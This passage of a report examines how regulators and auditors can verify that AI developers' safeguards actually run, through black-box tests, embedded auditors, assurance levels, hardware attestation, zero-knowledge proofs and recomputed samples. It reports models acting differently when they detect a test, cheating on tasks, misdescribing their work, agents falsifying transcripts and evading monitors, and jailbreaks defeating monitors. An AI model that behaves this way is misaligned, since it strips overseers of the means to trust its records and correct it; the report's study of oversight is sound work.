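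A newer experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as revealing that the task was a test.

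An inspector therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a safety margin, because he doesn't know whether his test makes the model look better or worse than it is. A model may also score well because it recognises the traps. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark. But it sometimes described its solutions falsely, and it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap.

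More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. An inspector has no such store of conversations unless users donate theirs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors actively look for bad behaviour. Outsiders have no access to the monitoring.

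Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of the model's own behavior. A classifier that only labels weapons questions is much less likely to respond to signs of a test, so the inspector can trust his findings about filters more than his findings about the model's behavior.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to guide a search for failures, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show. With the company's documents and internal test results, they can learn where problems are likely. An outsider could test for months without finding a weakness that either kind of access would reveal quickly.

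*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These are good reasons to include it, but the paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong. A dishonest developer could deliberately make the two differ, and Hsu and Arnesen found a difference without any such deception.

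Developers have answered part of the criticism by giving some testers more access. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR still had trouble measuring the model's abilities, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's frequent cheating. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

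Even with better black-box tests, an inspector cannot rule out a well-hidden backdoor, however many requests he sends. He also cannot test systems that have no public interface, such as a developer's research environment.

The table scores black-box testing against the five claims a developer makes when it says that a safeguard is deployed.

| Claim | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model that the developer tested | Weak for closed models | The inspector needs reference answers from the tested version, and a provider can hide a partial substitution |
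| The safeguard is active | Good for filters, poor for monitoring | About 20 well-chosen requests can reveal a missing filter, but a silent monitor leaves no trace |
| It covers every surface and user | Partial | The inspector can sample public surfaces, but not internal tools or other people's accounts |
| It stays on over time | Good for filters on public surfaces | Small daily tests are affordable, provided the developer does not recognise them |
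| It works as well as the developer says | Fair for ordinary failures, weak for attacks | Large random samples can bound an ordinary failure rate, but not what a skilled attacker could find |

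## What can auditors with inside access confirm?

An auditor with inside access can examine things a tester outside the company cannot see, such as a monitor that only alerts staff or an internal tool that customers never use. She works for an independent organisation, and the developer gives her access to its systems, records and staff, usually at its own offices and under a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

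### What an auditor can see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sorts an inside auditor's evidence into systems, people and documents. In the systems, the auditor can read the code that decides which requests reach a classifier, look up the current threshold and list the accounts that the company has exempted. She can also run the model with its safeguards off to see how much they contribute. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for one version as close as possible to the released product and another without safety filters or safety training.

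Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts people tend to ignore. Documents can record a company's own doubts. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that it occasionally updates its monitoring filters without checking whether they now miss more misconduct.

Even with all this, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part she examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. She might find the main product well protected while a preview version for business partners runs without a filter, or approve settings that an engineer changes the next day. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, not just one model.

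Deeper access to a model does not always help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internal activity each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups equally. These were laboratory experiments, mostly on tiny models, so they are a weak guide to auditing a company. But they suggest that a regulator could give up some access to a model's internals in exchange for something more useful, such as complete logs.

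### Checking that a classifier sees all traffic

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around specific safety claims that an auditor can verify or refute. Suppose a developer claims that its weapons classifier checks all traffic. The auditor first asks what "all" includes, since staff may use the model through internal tools, cloud companies may resell it, and vetted biologists may be exempt from the check.

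She then reviews the architecture. She and the engineers draw every route a request can take to the model and mark where the classifier sits on each. She reads the code to find out whether the software holds the answer back or sends it unchecked if the classifier crashes or responds too slowly. She also has to confirm that the servers run the code she read, for example by watching the company rebuild the program and comparing the result with the installed copy.

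Next she compares the model servers' list of every answer with the classifier's list of every score. If she picks 3,000 answers at random and finds a score for each, she can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of answers went unchecked. In a system that handles a billion requests a day, that could still leave nearly a million answers unchecked daily. Random sampling can also miss a small route entirely. If an internal tool without a classifier carries 0.01% of the traffic, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including any of it.

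She should therefore sample each route separately or, better, have a program match every entry in the two lists. Suppose the servers gave a billion answers and the classifier recorded 999.2 million scores, leaving 800,000 (0.08%) missing. If the missing scores are spread evenly across the routes, the classifier probably timed out occasionally. If they all come from one route, the classifier may not be installed there, and an attacker could send every request through that route.

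OpenAI's internal monitoring had a gap of this kind. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors missed the Hugging Face tests.

Logs can also be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated that break-in together. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had used techniques to falsify records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The auditor therefore also needs a record that neither the classifier's operators nor the model can edit, such as billing data.

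Finally, she runs unannounced tests. At random times, she uses ordinary accounts and internal tools to send harmless requests that the classifier should flag, then looks each one up in the logs. She can see whether a silent monitor raised an alert and how staff responded. The logs also cover the days between her tests, so she would notice a three-day gap that an outsider's occasional tests could easily miss.

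Inspectors already make unannounced visits to food and drug factories and nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues warn that such visits are harder at an AI company, where each visitor may need vetting, a company laptop and supervision. An auditor who already works in the building avoids most of these requirements.

At the end, the auditor might sign a statement that, from 1 to 30 September, the classifier scored at least 99.9% of answers on eleven listed routes, excluding 214 exempt accounts. This is much more useful than a claim that the classifier "checks all traffic", because a reader can see what it leaves out.

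### Four levels of assurance

How much to trust such a statement depends on how much the auditor had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The level describes the auditor's confidence in her conclusion, so a finding that a company's safeguards are terrible could have a high AAL.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can catch | What she can still miss | Rough cost |
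|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Glaring gaps and basic failures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
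| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

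For the classifier claim, an AAL-1 auditor could switch the classifier on and off and read the company's description of its routes, but she would mostly have to trust the company about coverage. Comparing the logs requires at least AAL-2 access, and even then she has to assume that the company has not forged them. This is reasonable when the most likely problem is carelessness, but a regulator cannot rely on it if a developer is determined to cheat.

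In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They stressed that their cost estimates were very uncertain, and the lower ones may be too low. METR and Redwood spent about $400,000 on AI analysis alone for an investigation with six days on site.

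### Is the classifier good enough?

A classifier can check every request and still miss many dangerous ones, so the auditor needs a standard to judge it by. AISI recommends that a developer work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep dangerous people from getting access and any that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
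3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan regular retesting.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

Auditors benefit when the developer writes down its requirement before seeing the results, because the developer then cannot pick a requirement that its product happens to meet.

The result can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example for misuse. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer combines that estimate with tests of the model's dangerous abilities and assumptions about attackers in an "uplift model" to work out how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. After launch, continued testing or a bounty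 programme keeps the estimate up to date, and the developer must respond if the risk becomes unacceptable.

A simplified example shows which parts an auditor can check. Suppose 1,000 people a year would seek a model's help with a weapon, and that this help would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add ten successful attacks a year. If the safeguards take 50 hours to defeat and only 2% of those people would persist that long, the model would add 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years.

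The auditor can check the 50-hour figure by hiring her own testers. She has no good way to check the 2% figure, and if the true share were 10%, the model would add one attack a year. The safety case is still useful because the developer has to state the 2% figure where a reviewer can dispute it.

Developers also test their safeguards in different ways, which makes the safeguards hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 GovAI report, makes seven recommendations for making tests more consistent. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each major way of using a model. These results would include how many harmless requests the company refuses, how easily testers can get past the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they do. The requirements would become stricter as models became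 more useful to weapon-makers, and vetted scientists could get looser safeguards with extra oversight.

The report also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine the results into a judgement about which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. A regulator could use these levels, but today's evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after launch, so the ratings would at first rest on only part of the evidence.

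### Who gets inside now

Government institutes have had some privileged access for longer than private auditors have. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards every week since May 2025. OpenAI gives this access under a voluntary agreement.

Most private evaluators could only query models through an interface until 2026. The table lists four arrangements that went further.

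| Auditor and company | People and time | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Covered only part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days | Seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model involved; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
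| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's three weeks at Anthropic are the best evidence so far that auditors with inside access can find problems that outside testing would miss. Charnock and colleagues report that whole categories of agent activity never reached the monitors, and that simple jailbreaks reliably defeated the monitors. A flaw in the software that sorted the activity could also leave more of it unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

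Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's new access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the METR team equipment and workspace.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI gives each team the access it needs for an agreed assessment. This is a limitation because an auditor with a narrow task is unlikely to find a route that nobody mentioned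 to her. The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use, so they will probably not establish whether the classifiers on OpenAI's public products check all traffic.

Companies commit to less in their written policies than these pilots deliver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and independent oversight was largely absent. Most companies could do much better by copying their rivals' best practices, which together would score 54%.

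The policies are loosely worded where they mention outsiders. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". A company could keep any of these promises by having an outsider test a model before launch, without letting anyone confirm afterwards that the safeguards are running.

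For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but finds that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The grades predate the autumn's agreements, which should improve at least two companies' results.

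### Can an auditor afford to be critical?

An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the company that pays her, even if her fee does not depend on what she finds. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor may find it hard to keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

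AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, for their reward not to depend on their findings, and for each company to have several evaluating organisations. Having several organisations makes it harder for one auditor who is friendly to the company to decide the outcome.

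An auditor can become as dependent on a company through access as through money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed those ties, and its public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence that it can resist them. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, because Anthropic can end the arrangement however honest METR is.

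### Examiners who stay

Brundage and colleagues warn that even correct audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They would check things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review launches and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings continuously. A certificate would no longer be valid once a condition it depended on changed. If an engineer raised the classifier's threshold, for example, the auditor would have to check again. The annual audits that some bills would require are too infrequent to keep up with such changes.

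Other industries deal with this by stationing examiners on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that bank examiners work continuously at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector. Charnock and colleagues want similar continuous assessment at AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every three months. An examiner who stays on site learns how the systems work and can check whether a fix lasts.

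An auditor may also become too friendly with the people she examines. Regulators reduce this risk by rotating inspectors and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Colleagues who work elsewhere could also review an AI auditor's findings.

However, the comparison with banking makes the present arrangements sound stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to be in the bank, while the six METR employees at Anthropic are there by invitation.

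### Secrets and scarce experts

Developers worry that auditors will leak their methods. Patent cases raise the same worry, so lawyers inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer from which they cannot take copies. An AI company can similarly have auditors work in its offices on its laptops, log what they open, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, an auditor might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

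Lawsuits are harder to guard against. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company may fear that a critical audit would also become evidence in a lawsuit. Confidentiality agreements cannot fully prevent this. If every company had to be audited, the careful ones would at least not be taking a legal risk that their rivals avoid.

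The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. Giving each of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study a team of six would require 72 permanent auditors who understood frontier models and did not work for a developer. Many of the best candidates hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let former employees help with narrow technical tasks. Software can do some of the work, but during their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

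### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

A company's internal auditors could do much of the routine checking. They are already on site, know the systems and create no new risk of leaks. They could compare the classifier's records with the servers' every day, and the outside auditor could test whether they had done it properly. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors insufficient on their own because they work for the company.

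Employees can also tell auditors about routes the company left off the auditor's list. Someone who knows about an unfiltered internal tool can reveal in one conversation what an auditor might take months to find. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell resident auditors about concerns they have not raised with management, although some may censor themselves when an auditor is around. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting employees who come forward and, at AAL-4, paying rewards for reports of hidden computing.

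The terms of an audit can weaken this channel. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A worried employee would therefore do best to tell the auditor where to find the evidence. Company culture also matters. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in its index, but says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

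## Can hardware or cryptography prove that a secret safeguard is running?

An auditor who has approved a classifier still has to trust that the developer's servers keep running it after she leaves. Engineers are working on three ways to check this without making the classifier public. Protected hardware can sign a statement about the software it is running, a cryptographic proof can confirm that a calculation was done correctly, and a checker can recompute a sample of past answers. In each case the developer first has to commit to exactly what it will run.

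### Committing to a safeguard

The developer commits to one version of the classifier with a hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can find another file that produces the same string. The auditor reads the classifier, computes its hash and records it. If the software on a server has the same hash, it is the software she approved.

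Cryptographers call a published hash a commitment, because the developer cannot change the file without changing the hash. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies the idea to whole models. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it.

A hash hides a large file well, but a rival may be able to guess the contents of a small one. If a developer hashed only its classifier's threshold, for example, a rival could hash all hundred or so possible values and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

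The fingerprint also has to cover more than the classifier's weights, or the company could run the approved classifier and ignore its output. It should include the threshold, any standing instructions and the code that stops a flagged answer. Every update changes the fingerprint, so when a company retrains a classifier, as Anthropic did in biology in August 2026, someone has to approve the new version.

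### Attestation from protected hardware

Some processors can sign statements about the software they run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a server starts, the chip loads the software into a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, and computes the software's hash. On request, it signs a document, called an attestation, that contains the hash. A regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the approved hash.

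*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to safeguards. A wrapper program containing a publicly known guardrail runs in the protected area. It loads the developer's agent as a secret input and passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For each request x and answer r, the hardware signs a document containing the wrapper's hash and Hash(x, r). The user can check that this guardrail ran before this answer, and nobody can attach the document to a different answer.

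That design keeps the agent secret and the guardrail public, but a developer whose guardrail is a secret classifier needs to hide both. The developer could publish only the wrapper, load the classifier as a second secret input, and have the wrapper add the classifier's hash to the signed document. Users would then have to rely on an auditor to confirm that the hash belongs to an adequate classifier.

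Attestation should require the least computation of the three methods, because the hardware computes the answer once, as usual, and adds only some encryption, hashing and a signature. Model size is a bigger obstacle. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

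A classifier is much smaller than the main model, so a developer could protect the classifier alone. But the developer would then also have to prove that the answers users received had gone through the classifier. Anthropic's newest design raises a further difficulty because its probe reads the main model's activations, so a protected probe would have to accept whatever numbers the unprotected model sent it.

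A regulator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only part of its traffic.

Researchers with physical access to protected hardware have broken its security. This weakness matters here because the company under inspection, or its cloud provider, owns the building where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A company has fewer resources than such a state and more to fear from a court, and a regulator could make tampering riskier by using sealed enclosures that record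 any attempt to open them.

Developers have their own reasons to build this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that keep data encrypted except on servers verified as trustworthy, and gives the security of the company's model weights as one motive. A developer could also release the key to its weights only to servers running the approved safeguard. This would prevent staff from starting an unfiltered copy by accident, but the company could still start one deliberately, because it trained the model and may have kept another copy of the weights.

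### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof confirms that a calculation was done correctly, so nobody has to trust the chip that ran it. The prover commits to the model's weights once. For each answer, it records the intermediate results of the calculation, commits to them, and expresses the claim that every step is correct as an equation between polynomials. The verifier tests the equation at a random point instead of repeating the calculation.

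This works because two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of N points at random, a false equation passes with a probability of at most

d / N

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. A false equation of degree one billion would pass less than once in 10²⁸ tries. The prover usually derives the random points by hashing its own commitments, so it can produce the proof without a live exchange. Adding random masks to the committed values keeps the proof from revealing the weights.

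These proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

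| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds | Yes |

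FlashProve takes about nine seconds of one GPU's time per request, though a single proof may take minutes to arrive because the system works in batches. Its overhead is about 72 times the computing needed to run the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, which costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A company could easily pay that for a few thousand answers, but no company would pay it for every answer.

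FlashProve's commitment to the weights also limits how much can be proved. It takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, which a system handling a billion requests a day would use up in 23 minutes.

The two newer systems also prove different things. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and neither setting confirms that the provider picked tokens at random as it should. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for auditors of open-weight models. FlashProve's default is less of a drawback for a classifier, which may only need to produce a single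 label.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can disagree. On one standard collection of text, Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to apply to the model they use. This is feasible, since Solberg's version keeps 79% of the usual speed when it handles 32 requests at once, but the developer would have to repeat its safety tests on the new version.

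The start-up Attestable has the same restriction. It announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved the problem of practical proofs, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. But Attestable's technical post lists whole-number matrix calculations and a 16,000-token cap as temporary limitations, and describes the speed measurements as alpha results.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to work with the model exactly as the company runs it. It checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation and allows for ordinary rounding errors. Song has demonstrated full proofs mainly on small models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. The default settings also allow a provider to skip just under half of the computation.

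That tolerance is reasonable for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but would be useless for a safeguard checked as part of the same calculation. Anthropic's latest classifiers add roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, so a company could switch them off and stay far below the limit. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version, and says a provider could cover them by committing to them separately.

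Proving separately that a small classifier ran would take much less computing than proving that the main model ran. If the classifier used 1% as much computing as the main model and proving multiplied that by 72, proving every check would add 72% of the main model's computing. A probe is harder to prove because the proof also has to establish that the probe's input came from the main model. Probes may therefore be among the safeguards that take the most computing to prove, even though they take the least to run.

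*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a compromise in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate results, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and checking takes 12 milliseconds. However, each check exposes some of the weights and could miss a small error elsewhere in the network. The method is better suited to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement than to the public.

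### Recomputing a sample of answers

A simpler method is to rerun some of the calculations. The company records each request, the answer, the classifier's score and the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. The auditor picks some records, runs the approved model and classifier on a machine she trusts, and compares the results. This needs no new mathematics, and each check takes about as much computation as the original request, or less, because a model can process a finished answer faster than it can generate one.

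Verification is difficult because results can vary slightly even when no one is cheating. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and with it the rest of the answer.

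*DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The verifier runs the recorded request and answer through the approved model, using the same seed and settings, and measures how far the recorded tokens differ from the model's predictions. She then tests whether rounding alone could explain the differences, or whether the provider used another model, a less precise copy or different settings. Because the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, rather than generating a new answer, one changed token does not spoil the comparison for later tokens.

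TOPLOC, also from 2025, compares the model's internal activations instead. According to Solberg, the provider stores a compact record of features of the activations, and a verifier runs the same model and checks whether its activations approximately match the record.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier's scores. If the company recorded 0.499 and the auditor gets 0.501, rounding is a fair explanation, even if the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but it isn't a fair explanation for a difference between 0.2 and 0.9. The allowance for rounding has to be small, because with a large one a company could use a slightly weakened model without being caught.

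Song points out that DiFR and TOPLOC require the verifier to have the weights, the full text and the seed, which customers of a closed model never get. An auditor working inside the company could have all three, but she would see customers' conversations and would need permission to read them.

### How many answers to check

Checking a sample is affordable with either recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs. If a developer skips the safeguard on 1% of its traffic, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching it, by the same formula that gives an attacker's chance over repeated attempts. If it skips the safeguard on 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These numbers are practically the same for a million answers as for a billion. At Solberg's price, 3,000 proofs would cost $192.

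Finding a small, deliberate exemption this way would cost far more. If a company turned off the classifier for 1,000 requests out of a billion, the auditor would need about three million checks, or $192,000 worth of proofs, for the same 95% chance of catching it. The auditor would also have to investigate each false alarm. If rounding made one legitimate answer in a thousand look suspicious, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms.

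The company must not know beforehand which answers she will choose. Otherwise it could leave the classifier off all day and run it only on the chosen 3,000. To prevent this, the company hashes every record as it creates it, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash covers the whole set. It sends that hash to the auditor before she draws her sample. To show that a record belongs to a set of a billion, the company needs to reveal only about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

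Even then, a company that wanted fewer refusals could deliver every answer unfiltered and calculate the scores just before sending the hash. Sending hashes more often would shorten the possible delay between delivery and scoring but not eliminate it. To rule out this workaround, the regulator would need evidence that the software holds each answer back until the classifier has scored it, which attestation can provide but a proof that the score is correct cannot.

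### What no proof covers

A proof confirms that the company ran the approved safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard works. A classifier that allows everything can still match its approved hash. Auditors with inside access still have to examine the classifier and test it against attackers before approving it. A proof also can't show that staff respond well to alerts, and poor responses were part of the problem before the Hugging Face break-in.

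Proofs also don't cover traffic that never reaches the proving system. Customers can help detect such gaps when the promise is about which model they are using, because a bank that pays for a particular model will complain if an answer arrives without its proof. But a regulator cannot count on users to report missing safeguards against misuse, since someone who wants help building a virus will welcome an unfiltered answer and won't ask for a proof.

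The regulator would need to know that the records include every answer. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for large training runs: a data centre explains what its chips were doing and shows that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a secret run. Sensors that measure power use could help check these accounts, though the workshop summary describes their readings as noisy and coarse. Such accounting is a promising way to detect a training run that occupies thousands of chips, but it would work poorly for checking that every answer was recorded. If a system handled a billion requests a day and 1% of its computing remained unexplained, 10 million answers a day could be missing from the records.

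The proving software can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

All these methods depend on cryptography, and some widely used cryptography is weaker than people thought. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. In *OpenAI,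 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The announcement gives a regulator good reason to ask which algorithms each system uses, though it does not imply that anyone can now forge an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Both companies urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the weaknesses are in the older methods it replaces, such as RSA and elliptic curves. If so, attestations signed with those methods would be the most exposed, because a forged signature could make it appear that software ran when it had not. Replacing a signing method can also be slow when the manufacturer has built it into the chip.

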